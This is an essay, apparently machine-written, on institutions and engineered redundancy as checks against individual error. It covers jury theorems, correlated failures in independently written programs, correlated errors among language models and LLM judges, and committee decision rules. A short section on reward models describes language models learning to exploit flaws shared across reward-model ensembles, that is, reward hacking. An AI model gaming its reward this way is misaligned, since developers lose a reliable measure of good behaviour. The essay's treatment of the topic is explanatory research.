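# Institutions as Error Correction for Individual Human Value Failures

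## The comparison between institutions and engineered redundancy

Institutions rarely leave a serious decision to one person. An appeal court reviews a trial judge's decision, and a second legislative chamber votes on a bill that the first has passed. This is partly because people get their facts wrong, but a second decision-maker can sometimes also stop bad decisions made out of prejudice, fear or love of power. Engineers have a comparable problem with components that break. They usually deal with it through redundancy, installing several components to do the same job so that the whole system need not fail when one does. The mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine out of unreliable parts, and *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) treats that as the same question one asks of a research group or a jury.

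In *Moore v. Dempsey* (1923), the United States Supreme Court considered a case from the American South in which a racially inflamed mob had terrorised the jury. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "an irresistible wave of public passion" had carried counsel, jury and judge along. The Court allowed federal judges to examine such a conviction through habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner challenges the lawfulness of a detention. Vermeule (2011), in *Second Opinions and Institutional Design*, reads this as an implicit argument for a "sober second thought". The federal judge need not be cleverer than the trial judge or know more about the crime, as long as the mob does not influence him.

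### Value failure and factual error

Suppose the jurors knew that the evidence was thin and convicted anyway, because they hated the defendants or feared the crowd. That is a value failure, in which a person acts on a motive or moral judgment that they, or others judging impartially, would reject on reflection. A juror who convicts because a witness lied convincingly makes a factual error, which is a false belief about the world, whatever the person's motives. A rough test is whether learning the missing fact would change the verdict, as it would for the deceived juror but not for the frightened one. In practice value failures and factual errors occur together, since prejudice usually also leads a juror to believe false things about the defendant.

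A second decision-maker can help correct a factual error by bringing more information or a different kind of expertise. To correct a value failure, it needs different motives, or at least freedom from the pressure that distorted the first decision. Vermeule collects arguments of both kinds from American and Canadian law. Defenders of upper chambers see the lower house as carried away by popular emotion, and Sir John A. Macdonald, Canada's first prime minister, accordingly praised his country's appointed Senate as a body for sober reconsideration. Defenders of judicial review of expert agencies worry instead about tunnel vision, and think that judges, as non-experts, will see what a specialist overlooks. In *The Risks of Deliberation* (2014), Vermeule describes second opinions as a leading precaution against lawmaking under the influence of passion or prejudice, that is, against value failures.

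This kind of review mostly limits the effects of bad values. The federal judge in a case like *Moore* keeps the jurors' hatred from taking effect but does not reduce it. Correction, in the strict sense, would change what the jurors value.

Writers on AI safety compare human value failures to problems found in machines. A machine-learning system can behave well on the kind of input it met in training and badly elsewhere (distributional shift), and it can go wrong on inputs that someone has built to fool it (adversarial examples). Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, sees no reason why human value functions, meaning whatever in people tells them which outcomes are good, should escape similar trouble. On that view, a decent clerk who turns cruel when given power over prisoners has met a distributional shift, and a voter manipulated by a demagogue has met an adversarial input.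 A passage in the wiki entry *Human safety problem* goes further and describes a person as a badly designed AI that is safe only in having passed certain tests on a narrow range of inputs. This is reasoning by analogy, but it suggests that if people fail somewhat as machines do, remedies for unreliable machines may be worth trying on people.

### Three ways to arrange a check

In parallel voting, several people or machines answer the same question and a rule combines their answers. Some aircraft carry three computers that run the same calculation, and a voting circuit passes on any result that at least two of them agree on. Machine-learning engineers combine the answers of several models in an ensemble. Juries, appeal panels and elections are the institutional versions. Voting works well against idiosyncratic errors, those peculiar to one member, because the other members outvote them.

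Serial review sends a decision through stages, any of which can stop it. The engineering counterpart is a gas line with two shut-off valves, either of which can cut the flow. A bill in the United States has to pass both chambers and get past the president, and then survive the courts if anyone challenges it. Smaller bodies also use serial review internally. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president on law, has an unwritten rule that one deputy drafts an opinion and a second deputy, who has had no earlier part in the matter, reviews it.

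Aksu gives the arithmetic for a gate of this sort. Passing a review multiplies the odds that a measure is good by the share of good measures the reviewer passes divided by the share of bad ones. If half of all measures are bad, and each reviewer passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad, one review moves the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, so 75% of the measures that pass are good. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, three reviews move the odds to 27:1, or about 96%, but only 73% of the good measures pass all three.

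A chain of vetoes has a moral drawback that the comparison with valves tends to hide. Shutting off a gas line is the safe choice, but leaving a society as it is may preserve an injustice, because the vetoes that would have stopped a cruel law also stop its repeal. Some constitutional devices change the default, for this reason or others. Vermeule compares the rule that a law must pass twice before it takes effect with the sunset clause, under which a law takes effect at once and lapses unless the legislature approves it again. Both require a second vote, but only the sunset clause lets the law operate in the meantime.

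The remaining arrangement is adversarial checking, in which the checker gains by finding fault. Examples include outsiders paid to break into a software firm's systems, defence lawyers in court, the opposition in parliament, and rival laboratories that want to disprove a famous result. An ordinary reviewer may share the motives of the person under review, or may just want to finish quickly. An adversary has a reason to look hard, and would probably let a smaller share of bad measures through. If that share drops from 30% to 10% while the reviewer still passes 90% of the good ones, Aksu's ratio rises from 3 to 9, the same as with two ordinary reviewers.

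The incentive can also be too strong. A critic who attacks everything rejects good and bad alike, which brings the ratio down to 1, where a check adds nothing. This is presumably why a judge usually decides instead of either adversary. The arrangement also depends on an adversary who actually fights, and Holmes included counsel among those the mob had carried along.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

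The classical mathematical result on parallel voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) lists its assumptions. All members are equally competent, and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Each judges independently of the others and of any outside influence. Each picks exactly one of two options, and the majority decides. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of members and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the members to repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the truth. As the number of tosses grows, it becomes more likely that most of them come up true.

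If three judges each have an independent 70% chance of being right, the first two agree on the right answer in 49% of cases (0.7 × 0.7), agree on the wrong one in 9%, and split in 42%. The third judge decides the split cases and gets 70% of them right, which adds about 29 percentage points, so the panel is right 78% of the time. With fifteen such judges, the majority is right 95% of the time.

The panel's gain over a single judge comes from cases in which the first two judges agree. When they split, the third judge decides, and the panel does no better than a single judge would. Levmore makes this point about the tie-breaker in *Appellate Panels and Second Opinions*, and proposes that one appellate judge should normally review a lower court's decision, with a second joining only if the first wants to reverse. If all the judges are equally good, this gives the same result as a full vote of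 three, because two agreeing votes already decide the outcome.

Some value failures are systematic rather than random. A bigoted judge is wrong every time the defendant belongs to the group he hates. If he sits with two honest colleagues who are each right 70% of the time, the panel decides those cases correctly only when both colleagues do, which is 49% of the time and worse than one honest judge sitting alone. If he sits with fourteen such colleagues, the majority is still right about 91% of the time. A large group therefore does protect against a corrupt or prejudiced member, but a small panel does so poorly.

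### When members err together

Everything above assumes that members err independently, meaning that one member's being wrong makes it no more likely that another is wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call this premise "notoriously violated". A secret ballot prevents one vote from influencing another, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, votes can still be wrong together if something else influences them all. Jurors hear the same witnesses, speak the same language, and sit in the same hot room. When they share a cause of error, one juror's mistake is a sign that the cause is present and that the others have probably made the same mistake.

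Engineers call the extreme form common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. Three backup pumps on a single power line, for example, will all stop in a power cut. The trial behind *Moore* had a jury to judge the facts, counsel to contest them and a judge to supervise both, but the mob outside kept all three from doing their jobs. Legislatures have a similar weakness. Rules that require two or three readings of a bill are meant to give tempers time to cool, but where a chamber has made such a rule for itself, Vermeule notes, a majority or supermajority can waive it when passions run high.

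Suppose that in three cases out of four the circumstances are favourable and each member is right 90% of the time, while in the fourth some shared influence (a persuasive false witness, a panic) leaves each member right only 10% of the time. Each member is still right 70% of the time on average, as before, but a majority of three is now right in 74% of cases rather than 78%, and a majority of fifteen in 75% rather than 95%. No larger body can do better than 75%, because adding members makes the majority more likely to be wrong in the unfavourable cases. Jury theorems that allow for common causes generalise this result, which the encyclopedia summarises by saying that the group "cannot beat the facts". In these theorems, the accuracy of a very large group tends to the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral.

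Statisticians have a compact way of expressing the loss. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two members: 0 if their errors have nothing to do with each other, 1 if they always err together. Then n members count for only

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent ones. The formula comes from the spread of an average. If members are independent, the variance of their average judgment is one member's variance divided by n, so it shrinks towards nothing as the group grows. If they are correlated, it is one member's variance times (1 − r)/n + r. The part with n in it shrinks and the r stays. The effective number is simply the size of an independent group whose average would wobble by the same amount. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to Kish's work of 1965 and points out that it supposes roughly equal correlation between every pair. *Agreement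 Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes the result as a size "in units of independent judges".

| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 15 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.5 |

As n grows, the effective number rises towards a ceiling of 1/r, which *RoPoLL* (2026) calls a saturation law. At r = 0.1 the ceiling is ten. If each member is right 70% of the time, the share of correct votes among a thousand independent members stays within a point or two of 70%. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of that share is between 14 and 15 points, about the same as for ten independent members. The 0.4 column is also realistic, since Kohli found that nine AI models acting as judges counted for about two independent ones.

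A correlation of only 0.1 between votes can remove almost all the benefit of majority voting in a large assembly, and modest influence from an opinion leader is enough to produce it. In a standard model of shared influence, each member copies the leader with some probability π and otherwise judges alone. Karge shows that, when the leader is exactly as competent as the members, the correlation between two votes is π squared, so members who follow the leader one time in three have a correlation of 0.11. Suppose everyone, including the leader, is right 70% of the time when judging alone. When the leader is wrong, each member's chance of voting correctly falls to about 47%, and a large enough assembly almost always makes the same mistake. A majority of fifteen such members is right about 82% of the time, but a majority of a thousand is right only about 70% of the time, about as often as the leader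 alone.

The effective number does not determine how often a majority is right, though people sometimes use it as if it did. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reports Kaniovski's result that competence and pairwise correlation together do not determine the majority's accuracy either. Suppose that, unlike in the copying assembly, circumstances raise each member's chance of being right to 85% in half the cases and lower it to 55% in the other half. The average is again 70% and the correlation again about 0.11, yet the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as this assembly grows, because each member's chance of being right never falls below one half. Aksu proves more generally that shared causes keep a committee's error rate above some minimum, however large the committee, exactly when they can push the committee below chance. This is more useful to know for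 a legislature or a jury, since a large body can overcome an influence that makes everyone slightly less accurate but is no safer than a small one when something like a panic turns most members toward the wrong answer.

If members tend to be wrong on different cases, r is negative and the formula gives an effective number larger than n. For example, three members with r = −0.2 count as five. Braha and de Aguiar describe work by Ladha in which negative dependence between groups improves majority decisions even when some of the voters know little. This is a reason to seat people with opposed loyalties on one committee, since their biases remain but push in different directions.

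Most real institutions discuss before they vote. Discussion makes members' errors more alike by giving everyone the same arguments, but it also gives each member more information. According to the encyclopedia, deliberation usually improves competence, except where misleading evidence spreads or a bad opinion leader emerges. Who listens to whom also matters. In Braha and de Aguiar's simulations, networks in which a few hubs reach everyone produced stronger correlation and less accurate majorities than networks of mostly local ties.

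### Values and the missing answer key

The comparison so far has assumed that there is a right answer to find. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* calls the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption of such theorems. Whether the defendant fired the gun has a correct answer, but whether the punishment is cruel may not, and critics have doubted that there is any fact for voters to track in a moral or political decision.

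Vermeule avoids this problem by assuming that the people who give opinions share their goals and differ only in information. He grants that two-chamber legislatures are often better understood as bargains between groups with different interests. Bargaining offers a different kind of protection. If the people a law would hurt control one of the chambers, they block it out of self-interest, without needing a theory of moral truth. This works well enough for groups that control a chamber, or at least have a vote, but does nothing for anyone else.

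The theorems' remaining requirement is weaker than it seems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there need only be some standard of correctness that does not depend on the voting itself, and a standard that a society constructed beforehand would qualify. The definition of value failure suggests one, namely what people would accept or reject on impartial reflection. Many of the jurors who convict while a mob watches would presumably conclude a few years later that they had failed to meet it.

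An engineer can test a pump against a known flow. Researchers who measure the correlation between AI judges' errors likewise need items with trusted labels, such as those used in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, to identify the errors. Moral questions have no such set of trusted answers, so nobody can calculate this correlation for a bench of human judges on whether their sentences are just. When the judges all agree, their agreement doesn't show whether they are perceptive or share a prejudice.

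The worst case is an error common to a whole society. In *Moore*, judges beyond the reach of the local crowd could correct the error. When nearly every educated person holds the mistaken belief, the appeal goes to someone who holds it too, as happened at each of the four stages of review in *Buck v. Bell*, the American sterilisation case of 1927. Majority voting then makes errors more likely, because Condorcet's theorem reverses when members are more often wrong than right. If each member has a 30% chance of recognising the wrong, a majority of a three-member panel recognises it 22% of the time, and a majority of a fifteen-member panel 5% of the time.

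## Independently written programs and AI models that fail together

In software, unlike in ethics, anyone with a trusted reference program can count how often separately written versions of a program go wrong on the same input. Engineers wanted that count because of N-version programming, an idea from the late 1970s in which several teams write the same program without consulting each other, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them give. By the mid-1980s, separately written pairs of programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg, where any disagreement between the two programs turned the signals red.

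The case for the method depended on versions failing independently. If they do, and each fails on one input in a thousand, two of them fail together on only one in a million.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, and a version failed a run if it crashed or if any result differed from the reference program's. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version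 so that one common test would not filter out shared faults. Then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs.

Individually, the programs were very reliable: six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more of them failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post on software engineering, gives the number expected under independence as about 127. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program 936 times, so they would have had about two failures in common if their failures were independent, but they had 325.

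Voting still helped. By the two researchers' later figures, a single version failed on average on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority vote of three versions failed on about 40. Their published failure counts imply that if the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about seventeen, but an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of nearly forty.

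### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

Four of the 27 programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the two comparisons can give different results in borderline cases. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, accounted for only one of the two possible arrangements. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The programmers had not copied from each other, but when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, their answers were surprisingly similar.

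Eckhardt and Lee had worked out the theory in 1985. Suppose one input in a hundred is tricky, each programmer has a 10% chance of mishandling it, and nobody errs on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.1% of inputs. Two independent versions would fail together on one input in a million, but these fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or a hundred in a million. If one version has failed, the input must have been a tricky one, so the chance that another version fails on it is 10% and not 0.1%. In general, if θ is the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a given input,

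P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Keeping the authors apart does nothing to reduce it.

Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests tend to catch the mistakes peculiar to one programmer, so that the mistakes left in a finished program are disproportionately ones that other programmers also make. A later comparison by Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together, perhaps because people who write tests overlook the same things as people who write programs. Similarly, colleagues who read each other's drafts could catch individual slips but miss any assumption they all share.

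### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped originate the method, and from his former students. They argued that the study measured casual classroom programming, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before anyone ran the million inputs. They also cited their own project, in which six versions written in six languages had hardly any identical faults.

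In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the Los Angeles project had never tested for independence. It had counted identical faults in the code, but a vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, and in their own data seemingly unrelated faults had often caused such failures. They added that the Los Angeles project's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which would make the versions more alike.

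The best evidence on this point comes from a NASA-led experiment at four universities, which tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports the results. The team included both Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics. According to the *Reply*, its programmers worked much as those in Los Angeles had, and the data again ruled out independent failures. Voting again helped, cutting the average failure rate from 0.006 for a single program to 0.0002 for three.

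All of these results came from students writing fairly short programs. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, and Lyu had been among the critics. Experiments may never settle the matter for life-critical software. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the reliability such software needs. For example, American aviation rules in practice allow a critical system no more than one failure in a billion hours, and nobody can test for long enough to measure how often two versions would fail together at that rate.

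### Programs written by AI

AI coding tools can now write dozens of versions of a program in an afternoon. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to such tools, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 screening tests. On a million inputs, 27 of those 48 never failed. At least two of the others failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

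Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is often not the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. In 81 of the 146 pairs where the programs were written in different languages and both failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

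Majority voting among three of the programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. It removed almost all errors peculiar to one program but did not remove errors that several programs shared. More than half of the failures by programs running alone came from one program, which failed 10,469 times, and two sound partners always outvote such a program. No trio failed on more than 419 inputs, which is close to the number on which a whole cluster of programs failed together. A trio with two members from that cluster gained nothing from voting on those inputs.

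Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, did the same on a wider range of tasks, with twelve models and 224 short programming problems. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests. Of the rest, 88% were fully correct on average. A vote of five raised that to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the expected improvement. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. The best pairing of models, at 97%, did slightly worse than its stronger member alone, at 98%. A committee that adds weaker members for variety can therefore lose more from their lower competence than it gains from their independence.

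### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 language models, mostly through their recorded answers to multiple-choice exams. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both missed a question. On the public leaderboard HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where 349 models answered questions that mostly had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. This matters for voting because a wrong option seldom gets more votes than the right answer unless the wrong votes concentrate on it.

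Two models agreed more in their errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. With those factors held constant, pairs of more accurate models still agreed more in their errors than pairs of less accurate ones. Knight and Leveson's conjecture about testing may apply here too, with better models having lost their individual mistakes and still failing on the questions that mislead nearly every model. The newest models in the leaderboard and hiring data are now well behind the best, so the percentages may have changed, but the trend with accuracy gives no reason to expect that errors have become less alike.

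Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interviews (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt a poor fit for the job, but an applicant wrongly rejected by one firm normally relies on the others to judge independently, and correlated models remove much of that protection. Yet the firms hired best when they all used recent models, which were more alike but also more accurate.

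### How much an unlimited majority can gain

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that approved or rejected items with known answers, such as factual claims, solutions to maths problems and pieces of code. In their statistical model, each committee member's vote depends on a hidden score that combines a component shared by all members with one specific to that member. The latent correlation ρ is the correlation between two members' hidden scores. For pairs of freely downloadable models from different families, ρ averaged 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that did not. For repeated answers from one model, the median ρ was 1.00, so polling the same model several times adds almost no information.

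The model gives a limit to what numbers can achieve. Write W for the common component, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Φ for the probability that such a quantity falls below a given value. A member who is right with probability p has a cutoff of Φ⁻¹(p), and is right when √ρ·W plus the member's own component stays below it. In a very large group the individual components cancel out, so the majority is right exactly when √ρ·W alone is below the cutoff. It is therefore wrong when W exceeds Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ, which happens with probability

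Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

For p = 0.8, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.84. With ρ = 0.6, √ρ is 0.77, so the majority is wrong when W exceeds 1.09, which happens 13.9% of the time. One member alone is wrong 20% of the time, so even an unlimited number of voters removes less than a third of the error.

| One member's error | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 29% | 34% | 37% | 39% |
| 20% | 3% | 9% | 14% | 17% |
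| 5% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 3.3% |

At a latent correlation of 0.6, when one of these 80%-accurate members is wrong, another is wrong about half the time. The correlation between their votes is about 0.37, which caps the effective number of members at fewer than three. The formula assumes equally accurate members with equal correlations, which no real panel has. Li and Hai give a plausible range of 21% to 90% for the share of a single member's error that survives at p = 0.8, depending on which pair of models one takes as typical.

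A panel can also change how many approvals it requires. If approving a bad item does more harm than rejecting a good one, it should require more than a bare majority. On items held back for testing, Li and Hai reduced the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 units by setting the threshold according to the relative harm of the two mistakes, while treating errors as independent. Allowing for correlation reduced it only slightly more, to 50.77. They also show that if members err together more on bad items than on good ones, a unanimous yes can be weaker evidence that an item is good than a divided vote, because unanimity is then partly a sign that the members are making the same mistake.

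### Reward models that share a flaw

The inputs in these experiments came from random generators and question banks, and nobody chose them to make the voters fail. A reward model works under harsher conditions. Developers train it on people's ratings to score a language model's answers, then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. Wherever the reward model overrates a kind of answer, training pushes the language model towards that kind. The reward model has roughly the job that values have in a person, since it determines which answers count as good, so such an error is the nearest engineered counterpart of a value failure.

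Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), tried ensembles of reward models as a remedy for reward hacking. The ensembles reduced it, and worked better when their members' training differed from the earliest stage than when it differed only in the last. They did not eliminate it, because all the members shared some flaws, such as overrating answers formatted as lists, and the language models learned to exploit them.

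Average error is a poor guide to the harm a shared mistake can do. If every member of an ensemble overrates the same answer out of a thousand, the average loss on a random test is tiny, but a language model trained to score well with the ensemble may end up giving that answer all the time. Human committees have a similar problem when a lobbyist or demagogue keeps trying appeals until one works on everybody.

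Developers now also use general-purpose language models as judges and run into similar problems. Kim and colleagues found that each judge they tested overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The overstatement tended to be largest for models from the judge's own company. A developer who used such a judge to train a new model would reward the errors the two shared.

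### What counts as too much agreement

All these comparisons need a baseline for how much agreement to expect from unrelated models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of baseline largely determines the result. Monoculture here means many decision-makers relying on the same model, or on models that make similar errors. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the 2025 study, so he is partly criticizing his own earlier method.

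Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same leaderboards with a technique from exam scoring, in which the chance of a correct response depends on both the model's ability and the question's difficulty. They gave each answer option its own difficulty, to account for plausible wrong answers. On HELM, most of the excess correlation then disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. The models' shared errors could simply have occurred because the same questions were hard for all of them.

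Their next experiment weakens that conclusion. The method has to infer difficulty from which models get a question wrong. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training data, the method attributed the models' shared errors to hard questions, so the correlation between them looked like noise. As they added other companies' models, correlation among the OpenAI models appeared. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible notion of difficulty can explain away any pattern of joint errors. They do not decide whether there is monoculture on HELM. They conclude that there is some on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where models cluster by developer and family in a way that difficulty does not explain.

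The baseline hardly matters for the reliability of a vote. Knight and Leveson wrote in 1986 that "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input", only that they do. The tricky inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's theory are difficult in this sense, and they make a majority fail as surely as copied code would. Li and Hai's common component can also be anything that influences all the voters at once, including a hard question.

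The baseline matters to someone deciding what to change. If models err together because they learned from the same material, adding a model trained on different material should help. If the question is hard, the new model will probably get it wrong too, and the panel needs better information or better judges. The existing members' votes cannot reveal which is the cause, as the OpenAI experiment shows. The same is true of a court whose judges all share a prejudice, since their rulings would make the cases they misjudge look hard.

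## Committees: experiments on group judgment, obedience and selfishness

Every committee needs a rule for how many members must say yes before it acts. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) shows how that rule changes the mistakes an organisation makes. In its model, people screen proposals that are either good or bad. Each person approves a good proposal with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability p₂, and can tell colleagues only yes or no.

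### Screening by one, by all and by any

Two people can share the screening in two ways. In a hierarchy, Sah and Stiglitz's name for serial review, a proposal needs both approvals and passes with probability p². In a polyarchy, either person can approve alone and a proposal that one rejects goes to the other, so a proposal passes with probability p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p).

Suppose two people judge proposals independently, and each approves 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones. Requiring both approvals lets through 64% of the good proposals and 9% of the bad. Requiring only one lets through 96% of the good and 51% of the bad. The same calculation works for three people.

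| Approvals needed | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person deciding alone | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% | 55 points |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% | 45 points |
| All of three | 51.2% | 2.7% | 48.5 points |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 21.6% | 68 points |
| Any of three | 99.2% | 65.7% | 33.5 points |

The last column measures performance when good and bad proposals are equally common and a bad one does as much harm as a good one does good. In that case, adding a second person helps if both must approve and hurts if one approval is enough. The two rules differ only on proposals that split the pair. These two people split on 32% of good proposals and 42% of bad ones, so a split proposal is more likely to be bad and the pair should reject it. If bad proposals are rarer or less harmful, so that the total harm at stake is less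 than about 76% of the total benefit, the pair should accept split proposals instead. Except at that break-even point, one of the two rules always beats a single person, if we ignore the extra reading time.

For larger committees, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows that a simple majority is best when the stakes balance and members are as likely to reject a good proposal as to accept a bad one. A committee should require more approvals if it sees worse proposals. It should also require more if it has more members, but the number of approvals should rise by less than the number of members.

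Organisations can also combine the forms. If two pairs each work as a hierarchy, and approval by either pair is enough, 87% of good proposals and 17% of bad ones pass, which beats a single person on both counts. Sah and Stiglitz compare this loosely to a market economy, where an inventor turned down by one firm can try another. In theory, an organisation could screen perfectly by stacking such arrangements on top of each other, provided its members' judgments were better than random. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, Sah (1991) compares this to a theorem by Moore and Shannon about building reliable systems from unreliable components, and points out that perfect reliability takes an infinite number of components, and therefore an infinite cost. The formulas also assume that members err independently, which the panels of AI models did not do.

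Sah and Stiglitz's model of appointments is more relevant to values. Suppose the head of a hierarchy picks both his own successor and his subordinate's, while in a polyarchy each person picks his own successor. The hierarchy more often ends up with two competent people or two incompetent ones, and the polyarchy with one of each. If average output is the same, a society that dislikes risk should prefer the polyarchy. Honesty probably works the same way, since a corrupt head who fills every post removes the colleague who might have objected.

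In their main model, though, Sah and Stiglitz assume that members share the same objectives and differ only in judgment, and they count a proposal as good if it profits the organisation. A board that used their best rule to choose among ways of dumping waste in a river would get better at choosing the profitable ones.

### Monetary policy by individuals and by groups

Alan Blinder left his post as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, thinking that committees are slow to move. Blinder and Morgan (2000) tested this in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* by having Princeton students set interest rates for a simulated economy. In each of 20 sessions, five students played ten games alone, ten as a group, ten more alone and ten more as a group. The group needed a majority to decide in one block of group games and unanimity in the other.

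Each game lasted 20 simulated quarters. The economy began with unemployment at 5% and inflation at 2%, and the players' task was to keep them there. At a random point in the first ten quarters, demand permanently rose or fell. Nobody told the players when or in which direction, and random noise made the change harder to spot. For each quarter they scored

100 − 10 × |unemployment − 5| − 10 × |inflation − 2|,

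and each change in the interest rate cost them ten points. Their pay depended on their scores.

Groups scored 88.3 on average and individuals 85.3. Groups' scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 4.7 against 10.1, so they seem to have avoided some of the worst games. Individuals' first change to the interest rate was in the wrong direction 15.7% of the time, against 9.5% for groups. Contrary to Blinder's impression, groups did not need more data before acting. They waited 2.30 quarters on average and individuals 2.45, a difference well within chance. Groups probably took more clock time, but the experimenters did not record it. In a second experiment, students guessed whether an electronic urn held mostly red or mostly blue balls. Groups had nearly the same advantage, scoring 86.8 against 83.7 for individuals.

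Groups did better than individuals, but by much less than simple voting theory predicts. If five people each get the direction wrong 15.7% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority would be wrong only about 3% of the time. The groups were wrong three times as often. All five members saw the same noisy figures, so a misleading quarter probably misled most of them at once.

Vote-counting alone did not explain the groups' scores. Neither the average, the median nor the best member's individual record predicted a group's score well. When students went back to playing alone, they scored 3.2% higher than in their first ten games, although they had not improved at all within those ten. They apparently learned something from the group that practice alone had not taught them, so committees can also improve their members' individual performance, at least on reasoning tasks.

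The decision rule made almost no difference. Groups scored 88.0 under majority rule and 88.6 under unanimity, because once three or four students agreed, the others almost always went along immediately. This did no harm when the only question was what the economy was doing, but a member with a moral objection might give in just as quickly.

In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan (2008) repeated the monetary experiment with 252 students at Berkeley. Groups scored 86.6 and individuals 81.1, a wider gap than at Princeton, and the weaker players gained most from the group. After allowing for ability, groups of eight scored about 1.3 points higher than groups of four. In half the sessions the best individual player became leader, announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double. Groups with leaders did no better than groups without. Blinder and Morgan admit that a 90-minute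 session leaves little room for leadership, so the result is better evidence about the effect of appointing a chairman than about the effect of having a good one.

### When the group shares a motive

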